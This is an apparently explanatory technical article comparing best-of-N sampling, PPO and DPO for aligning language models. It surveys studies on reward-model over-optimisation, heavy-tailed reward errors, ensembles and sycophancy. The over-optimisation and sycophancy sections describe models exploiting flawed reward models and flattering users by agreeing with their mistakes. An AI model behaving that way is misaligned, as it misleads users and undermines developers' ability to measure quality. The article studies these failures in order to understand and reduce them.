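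The team then asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare summaries. The volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of 272 judgements. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 64% if the judgements are treated as independent, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because most summary pairs received two judgements. The volunteers preferred the SFT model to PPO in 43% of 122 judgements, with an interval of about 34% to 52%, so this human test gives only weak evidence that PPO improved on SFT.

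How often GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's depended on the wording of the question. It chose DPO 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the question also asked for concision. Human judges chose DPO 58% of the time. With the simpler wording, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The main summarisation results use the wording that asks for concision.

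For dialogue, DPO matched or beat best-of-128 from the finetuned Pythia-2.8B when GPT-4 judged both against the preferred answers in the dataset. The researchers tried $N$ = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128, and best-of-$N$ improved little at the top of that range. They also barely tuned DPO, so neither too small an $N$ nor careful tuning of DPO explains the result.

However, the dialogue experiment is a poor test of DPO against PPO. The researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a public PPO model beat the base Pythia-2.8B model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. They also did not check GPT-4's dialogue judgements against people's. In one example, a user asks for 7 plus 2. DPO's answer gives nine and then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", but GPT-4 chose the dataset's answer, which was just "11", and called it accurate.

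*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois et al., 2023) ranked a range of training methods twice, once with human annotators and once with simulated ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with PPO scored about ten points higher than an SFT model with both human annotators (55.1% to 44.3%) and simulated ones (46.8% to 36.7%). The absolute win rates were less reliable. Human annotators gave ChatGPT 52.9%, slightly below PPO, while simulated annotators gave it 61.4%. Simulated annotators can therefore separate methods that are far apart, but a lead of two or three points needs confirmation from people.

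### PPO against DPO in later work

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most controlled comparison of the two training methods in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, with DPO and separately with PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same preference pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 56.8, and training on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, raised the average to 61.0 with DPO and 62.2 with PPO.

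Most of the 11 benchmarks test things like arithmetic, coding, factual knowledge and safety, so their average is only loosely related to which answers people prefer. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to open-ended instructions, PPO's lead was larger, at 3.4 points. PPO also did better at coding and reasoning, but averaged 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The choice of preference data mattered much more than the algorithm, with DPO's overall average ranging from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) also reports a higher length-adjusted win rate for PPO (51.9%) than for DPO (44.7%) after training on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO's answers tended to be longer.

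Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues found the opposite order in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025). They compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all starting from SFT versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Every algorithm had the same compute budget and a search over three settings. The paper's abstract lists "Best-of-N" among the top performers, but this was best-of-N cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of 2, 4 or 8 samples. Another of the algorithms, rejection sampling optimization (RSO), also trains on selected samples. Each trained model then gives a single answer, so the benchmark doesn't directly test best-of-N at inference.

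These are some of the win rates against the SFT model, with a 7-billion-parameter model as judge:

| Algorithm | How it learns | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning, with the average score of a group of answers as the baseline | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | An older, simpler form of reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | Online version, with new pairs during training | 69% | 69% |
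| Best-of-N cloning | Imitates the best of $N$ samples | 68% | 58% |
| RSO | Learns from selected samples | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning with a value function | 58% | 59% |

Each figure rests on 200 prompts, so chance could move it by six or seven points either way. The judge was also only about 70% accurate. The first four methods are nearly tied on summaries, but PPO trails by ten points or more, which is harder to attribute to chance. Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO's limits on each update, combined with a KL penalty, constrained the model too much.

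The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the Gemma study tested online DPO while Ivison's team tested ordinary DPO. PPO may beat ordinary DPO but lose to online DPO, although the two teams also used models of very different sizes and different PPO implementations.

### Selecting from models that are already finetuned

Best-of-N can also improve a model that has already been finetuned. Ivison and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from their SFT model and selected one with each of four reward models. This raised average scores by between 5.8 and 10.3 points on the benchmarks that require long answers. PPO with the same reward models raised average scores by between 4.8 and 6.0 points, but that average covers the full suite, including benchmarks where preference training hardly helps. Because the two averages cover different benchmarks, they don't show which method made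 better use of the reward models.

Whitaker (2024) tried best-of-10 on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 20.5% to 29.0%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to the judge preferring best-of-10 to the model's ordinary answer about 61% of the time. The average answer grew only slightly, from 1,795 to 1,895 characters.

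*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a more systematic study, found much smaller gains. It drew up to 16 answers from the same model and used two public reward models, ArmoRM and FsfairX, to choose among them. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long, averaged 29.2% for single samples and only 30.0% and 31.2% with the reward models. An "oracle" that always picked the answer with the best benchmark result reached 41.2%, so the samples contained better answers that the reward models mostly missed.

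The length adjustment might explain some of the disagreement with Whitaker, though his answers grew by only 6%. The studies also used different baselines, reward models and sampling settings. Neither study tested the other's set-up, so the size of the gain on this benchmark is still uncertain.

DPO has produced larger gains from the same starting model. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports a length-controlled win rate of 39.2% for DPO, and 47.2% in a variant that used ArmoRM. The first figure is close to Song's oracle and the second is above it. These numbers come from separate papers, and the starting model's own score varies between papers. It is 22.9% in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), by Bai, Zhang and colleagues, but 29.2% in Song's study. Song's baseline is the higher of the two, so it probably doesn't explain why best-of-16 scored so much lower.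 On this evidence, DPO beats best-of-16 with an ordinary reward model on AlpacaEval 2, but testing both methods in one study could change the size of the gap or even reverse it.

Bai's team ran three rounds of online DPO on the model, with a small reward model ranking the answers. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 33.9% after two rounds, then fell to 33.2% after the third. The plain win rate rose from 22.6% to 33.0% over the same two rounds, similar to the gain Whitaker got from best-of-10. So the advantage of training over sampling on this model depends heavily on which best-of-N result you believe.

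Preference training may also reduce the gain from best-of-N. Song and colleagues found that versions of the Llama model trained with DPO and related methods varied less in score between sampling runs than the original on most benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. The original model's standard deviation between runs was 0.88 points. Because each run averages 805 prompts, this implies a variation of roughly 25 points between answers to a single prompt. When training reduces that variation, the best of 16 answers exceeds the average by less. This fits the WebGPT result, where selecting from the PPO model added little to selecting from the SFT model. However, Song and colleagues did not run best-of-N on the DPO models, and selection could still improve answers somewhat even with less variation.

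### Do the comparisons treat both sides alike?

| Comparison | Judge | $N$ | Shared preference data or reward model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N and PPO, in *WebGPT* | People | 64 | Same reward model | Best-of-N better |
| Best-of-N and DPO, by Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 | Up to 128 | Same preference data | DPO equal or better |
| PPO and DPO, by Rafailov and colleagues | People and GPT-4 | None | Same preference data | DPO better |
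| PPO and DPO, by Ivison and colleagues | Eleven benchmarks | None | Same preference data | PPO slightly better |
| PPO and online DPO, by Spangher and colleagues | 7B model | None | Same reward model | Online DPO better |
| Best-of-N in Song's study and DPO in *AlphaPO* | AlpacaEval 2 | 16 | No | DPO better |

WebGPT is the only experiment in the table that uses the same reward model for best-of-N and PPO and has people judge the answers. Even there, the reward model's training data favoured best-of-N. In the DPO paper, best-of-N depended on a separate reward model, so DPO could win because that reward model was poor. Such a win would still be a fair reason to prefer DPO in practice, but it would be weak evidence of how well best-of-N could do with a better reward model.

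The amount of tuning also differed. Rafailov's team searched over $N$ and temperature but hardly tuned DPO, while Song's team tried up to 16 samples and Whitaker reported only best-of-10. PPO's results depend heavily on the implementation. It did poorly in the dialogue experiment, where it was represented by one public model, and led modestly in Ivison's study after the researchers had found that the size of the KL penalty mattered.

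How much best-of-N improves on a single answer also depends on how the model produces that answer. In Song's study, random samples from Llama 3 8B were correct 31.8% of the time on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, was correct 58.5% of the time. Best-of-N with the two reward models reached 60.4% and 62.2%, almost double the score of random samples but only two to four points above greedy decoding. On grade-school arithmetic, best-of-N led greedy decoding by more than 16 points. Greedy decoding usually beat random sampling, but on AlpacaEval 2 random samples scored slightly higher for most models.

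Longer answers can win without being better, and reward models can share this bias. Stiennon's team had annotators make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored that version higher only 63% of the time. Selecting or training with that model would favour length more than people do. Length matters most when a model first moves from SFT to preference training. In Bai's experiments, DPO nearly doubled the average answer of Zephyr-7B, a finetuned open model, from 916 to 1,752 characters. Its plain win rate rose by 9.8 points and its length-controlled win rate by 7.4, so most of the gain remained after correcting for length. Online DPO on Llama 3 8B barely changed the length.

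*LSC-DPO* (October 2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure on AlpacaEval 2 because preference training can lengthen answers. Its main evaluation omits Arena-Hard, another popular benchmark, because earlier published results used an older GPT-4 model as judge. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark.

No experiment in the table gives best-of-N and a trained model the same amount of computation per answer. WebGPT's best-of-64 had a ten-point advantage over PPO, but it used much more computation because it generated 64 attempts per answer, while PPO generated one. The comparison fairly tests which answers people prefer, but not which method gives the best answer for a fixed amount of computation.

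### Which ranking survives?

The best-supported finding is that people prefer the answers of preference-based methods to those of SFT. Human judges favoured PPO over SFT in three projects, on summaries, web answers and general instructions, and the result for summaries held after a correction for length. In WebGPT, human judges also preferred best-of-N to SFT. The size of the advantage is less certain, because SFT often had weaker data or less careful tuning. Rafailov's small human study found no clear difference between PPO and SFT.

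In a single web-browsing experiment, people preferred best-of-N to PPO when both used the same reward model and compute was not limited. This is a reasonable starting assumption for other tasks, but not an established rule. The case for DPO is somewhat stronger than the case for best-of-N. DPO matched or beat best-of-128 in Rafailov's experiments, and the results on Llama 3 8B also lean toward DPO, but language models judged all of these comparisons.

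Whether PPO or DPO wins depends on the implementation, the data and whether DPO trains on fresh answers. In Ivison's study, the choice of dataset changed scores several times as much as the choice of algorithm. The models in these experiments are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The largest was WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and most had between 2 and 13 billion parameters. Stronger models may produce better candidates for best-of-N, but they may also start with fewer of the faults that preference training removes, so the gap over SFT could be larger or smaller today.

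## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

Reward models are sometimes inaccurate, and any method that optimises for high scores will tend to find answers whose scores are too high. Mild optimisation against a flawed reward model usually still improves the answers. Beyond some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, and researchers have found it with best-of-N, PPO and DPO. Best-of-N often suffers less in practice, mostly because it optimises less strongly, but also because its design limits some kinds of damage.

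### How selection amplifies a small error

Suppose a reference model answers the lost-glove prompt with a dull two-sentence story 69% of the time, a good two-sentence story 30% of the time, and a rambling page-long story 1% of the time. People would rate these 0, 1 and 0.2. The reward model scores the two-sentence stories correctly, but it gives the page-long ones 1.1 because it learned from its training pairs that longer answers are usually better. A developer who tested the reward model on random pairs of these stories could easily miss this flaw, because it would put only 0.6% of the pairs in the wrong order.

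| $N$ | Chance of returning a page-long story | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.09 | 0.26 |

Best-of-N returns a page-long story whenever one appears among the samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. The gold reward peaks at 0.90, around $N = 11$, and by $N = 256$ it is lower than for a single draw. The proxy reward keeps rising with $N$, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

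The gold reward falls here because the overrated stories are also bad. Errors unrelated to quality would do less harm. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of any gain in proxy reward that comes from better quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. With equal variances, half of every gain comes from quality, and the gold reward never falls.

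### Gao's experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against each proxy, using best-of-N and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty.

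The gold reward first rose and then fell with both methods. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, whose average gold reward is set to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ the damage from over-optimisation. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes to the model.

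The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the gold reward peaks at about 150 samples, and the whole benefit is lost at about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

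Larger proxies led to less over-optimisation, and $b$ shrank smoothly as they grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The team also tried a 6-billion-parameter language model in place of the 1.2-billion one. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same, so it was no better at exploiting the proxy's errors. The team tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

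Best-of-N seems to go wrong much sooner than PPO on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence, because PPO needs far more KL divergence for a comparable effect. The methods look far more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO at first needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher than best-of-N's. This second comparison is probably the most direct evidence on whether best-of-N is inherently safer, and it suggests that the reward model's errors do about as much harm under either method at the same proxy reward.

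Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't change the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on PPO's settings. Collecting fresh preferences during training looks more promising. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculate that splitting a run into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold reward.

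The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-N picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's. Most people would presumably choose the sponge, so the gold model also has faults, and the experiment can't measure how much harm those faults would do.

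### DPO over-optimises too

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a paper led by DPO's first author, studies this in Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained the models to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

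Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. When $\beta$ was low, which allowed large changes, the 6.9-billion-parameter models typically did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Penalising length changed the curves, but win rates still fell. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a parabola in $d$, the shape Gao found for best-of-N. The fit therefore confirms the rise and fall but doesn't show that DPO behaves more like PPO than like best-of-N.

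DPO goes wrong for a somewhat different reason than RLHF. Suppose one annotator prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged answer C. If A and B were equally probable under the reference model, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model also makes them equally probable. A model that gives A half the time and B half the time meets this condition, but so does a model that almost always gives C and gives A and B equally rarely. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so many unjudged answers could become likely in this way.

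The usual training statistics are not a reliable warning either. Among models of the same size, the researchers found no clear relationship between how well a model ranked preference pairs and how often its summaries won.

### How much does more preference data help?

Gao's team found that more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but no simple formula described by how much. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. After training on $M$ comparisons, the gain in gold reward from optimising up to a KL divergence of $K$ is at most

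$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ is the limit on any method from the earlier section on KL divergence. The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The best of that many normal draws lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, further optimisation can't raise this limit, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good.

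The independence assumption is strong. It implies that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers. The formula therefore needs experimental support.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The team varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and tested best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any $N$. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one in $M$.

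Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds slightly less to the peak than the last. The exact formula is less certain, because a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test and fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. With the larger proxies and error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Random disagreement reversed about a third of the labels but did not change the overall pattern. However, the team increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so some of the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

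Aouad and colleagues got similar results with a second method, which approximates RLHF's exponential optimum without training a language model, by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers according to their proxy rewards. Reweighting can only favour answers that the reference model has already produced, and the KL divergence within the sample can't exceed $\log 8192$, or about 9. PPO can move much further from the reference model and make very improbable answers common. The result therefore supports the formula for RLHF's optimum fairly close to the reference model, but is little evidence of what PPO would do with the same proxy.

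### When a KL penalty gives no protection

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to limit the harm a flawed reward model can do. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection depends on how likely extreme errors in the reward model are. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as with large stock market moves. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

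Suppose the probability that the reward model's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 15 points of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above 10,000, but only 0.1% of the time, it still gains about 15 points, and the KL divergence falls to 0.02. By choosing rarer and more extreme errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its answers are on average no better than before.

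This trick fails when errors and quality are light-tailed. If the proxy reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average proxy reward by at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if light-tailed errors are unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true quality of the optimum without limit.

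Heavy-tailed errors can hurt best-of-N too. The paper also considers keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-N does when $N$ is large. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, average quality returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises, because the highest scores almost always come from huge errors.

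The reward models the team tested looked light-tailed. Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so worse errors may exist.

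Heavy tails therefore probably didn't cause the gold reward to fall in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors were related to quality, as with the page-long stories, which were both overrated and bad. Even a reward model that is right on average can fail in this way. Suppose it scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores will then mostly go to middling answers with large positive errors, and strong selection will pass over the excellent ones.

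### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should remove some of the errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a set-up like Gao's with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

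In experiments with ensembles of proxy reward models, best-of-N showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples when it used the ensemble's lowest score or a penalty for disagreement between the proxies. Using the simple average still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken proxy can raise the average a lot. Ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single proxy.

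Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-N. Ensembles reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward. Most PPO runs stayed below a KL divergence of 150, whereas best-of-N with 12,500 samples has a KL divergence of 8.4. The two estimates use different methods, so their ratio is only rough, but PPO clearly had more room to exploit the proxies.

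Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when scoring the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

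Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. Summaries chosen by best-of-N had an average win rate over the SFT model of 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better when the judge was PaLM 2, which did not have that training, but the results showed more over-optimisation under RLHF.

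Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members make. After RLHF with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. A summariser trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a matching proof that, as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out and optimisation approaches the result for the average reward model, including any bias its members share.

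Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less, a single network with three scoring layers, which also reduced over-optimisation under PPO. But the three scorers share almost all of their weights, and Eisenstein's results suggest that scorers this similar will share many errors.

### Sycophancy

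A reward model can also learn mistakes from annotators, such as a preference for sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although truthfulness also helped.

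They then ran best-of-N with up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, using the reward model from Claude 2's training. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing a factual answer to fit the user's opinion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, repeating mistakes about poems became more common, as did giving feedback biased toward work that the user liked. The method may not explain this apparent advantage for best-of-N, because the two tests started from different models and the reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts.

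The reward model still scored many truthful answers below sycophantic ones. When the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it scored, the top-scoring answers were less sycophantic. In a harder test, they prompted a model to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. For the most difficult misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced this to about 25%, so in roughly half of these cases a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

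Later work attributes less sycophancy to preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that people's preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares several open models at successive stages of training and concludes that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and SFT, and secondarily from preference training. If so, best-of-N doesn't avoid sycophancy by leaving the weights unchanged, because it samples from a model that is already sycophantic. To reduce sycophancy, it needs a reward model that reliably gives sycophantic answers lower scores.

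### Is best-of-N safer than training?

Best-of-N is safer in practice mainly because it optimizes the proxy reward less strongly. With 64 samples, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 3.2, and going much further would take thousands of samples, which is impractical for most applications. Eisenstein and colleagues used the same reward models for best-of-N and RLHF, and they report the evaluation reward actually falling only for RLHF, which had moved much further from the reference model. When best-of-N raises the proxy reward as high as PPO does, Gao's results give little reason to expect better answers from it.

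Unlike training, best-of-N guarantees that no answer becomes more than $N$ times as probable, however wrong its score is, as shown in the earlier section on KL divergence. The guarantee helps much less with common faults, because a page-long story that appears in 1% of draws makes up 47% of the answers at $N = 64$.

Best-of-N is also less sensitive to the size of an error, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the reward model gave the page-long stories a score of 3 instead of 1.1. Best-of-4 would still return one of them 4% of the time. In RLHF's ideal optimum with $\beta = 0.5$, their share would rise from 3% to 58%. RLHF can do better when the error is small. With the original score of 1.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, its optimum has an average gold reward of 0.93, while best-of-N never gets above 0.90.

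Best-of-N with a modest $N$ is the safer choice when the main worry is rare answers that the reward model scores far too highly. It offers much less protection against faults that are already common in the reference model's answers, such as padding or flattery. Best-of-N is also easier to correct, because a developer who discovers a flaw in the reward model can immediately lower $N$ or replace the reward model. A model trained on the flawed scores has to be rolled back to an earlier version or trained further.

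## How many samples should be drawn?

The right number of samples depends on how often the reference model produces a good answer and how reliably the reward model identifies one. Too few samples may not include a good answer, while too many will probably include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. This is why quality in Gao's experiments rose with $N$, peaked and then fell.

### Finding at least one good answer

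If a fraction $p$ of the reference model's answers to a prompt are good, the chance that $N$ samples include at least one is $1 - (1-p)^N$. A 95% chance requires $N = \log 0.05 / \log(1-p)$, which is about $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

| Share of answers that are good | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

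A reference model's coverage is the probability it assigns to good answers. Suppose one in 200 of a base model's responses to the lost-glove prompt is a good story. Best-of-N then needs about 600 samples per request for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If supervised finetuning raises the share to one in ten, 29 samples are enough. If the base model's share is only one in 10,000, best-of-N is impractical for most purposes, but finetuning might still raise the share enough.

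The formula describes a single prompt. For sets of problems, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share solved by at least one sample grows roughly with the logarithm of $N$ in several fields where a computer can check the answers. Each tenfold increase in samples therefore solves about as many new problems as the last. The first few samples solve the easy problems, and later ones mostly help with the hard ones.

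These figures all assume that something picks out the good answer once it appears. A set of 598 samples from the base model contains about three good stories and 595 bad texts. If the reward model ranks a bad text above a good story only 1% of the time, about six bad texts will still outrank a typical good story. Low coverage therefore also makes selection harder, because the reward model has to reject far more bad answers for every good one.

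### Putting examples in the prompt

A developer can raise the share of good answers without finetuning by putting examples in the prompt. If the prompt contains several requests, each followed by a good short story, the model is much more likely to write another good one. The style of the examples matters as well as their content. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) rewrote example answers in a more suitable style before adding them to the prompt, and obtained small gains on alignment benchmarks.

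*Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) combines this idea with selection. For each request, the method retrieves similar examples that earned high rewards, has the reference model rewrite them in the format and style of the task, and adds them to the prompt. Best-of-N then samples and selects as usual. On safety and mathematics benchmarks, the method did better than ordinary best-of-N with the same number of samples, and needed fewer samples to reach a given score. It needs a stock of high-reward examples, which is easier to build for arithmetic than for stories.

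Giving a model examples may make each additional sample more useful. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) tested video-generating models on an artificial colour-scrambling task that could not have appeared in their training data. More examples and more attempts each lowered the error, and together they lowered it by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the researchers selected the attempt closest to the correct output, so the experiment shows the gain possible with perfect selection. A real reward model would capture only part of that gain.

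### Does reinforcement learning find answers that sampling can't?

Enough samples from the starting model should include the trained model's good answers if training only makes those answers more frequent. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems does only that. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *ProRL*. After unusually long training on varied tasks, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that its starting model failed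 on every attempt.

Both results could be right, since the amount and variety of training differed. The dispute matters less for best-of-N than it might seem. Yue's count includes every correct answer among the base model's attempts, even one that no reward model would have picked. Raising a good answer's frequency from one in 200 to one in two is also a large practical gain, even if the answer isn't new.

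### Why more samples can make answers worse

The number of samples at which best-of-N starts to do harm varies widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at roughly 64 to 256. AlpacaFarm's results showed a decline after only 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, according to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025). Coste's team used an ensemble of reward models and saw no decline at 12,500 samples.

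Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived limits on the harm from the size of the reward model's errors. Write $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the reward model's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper measures the reward model's quality by its average squared error on ordinary answers from the reference model:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big].$$

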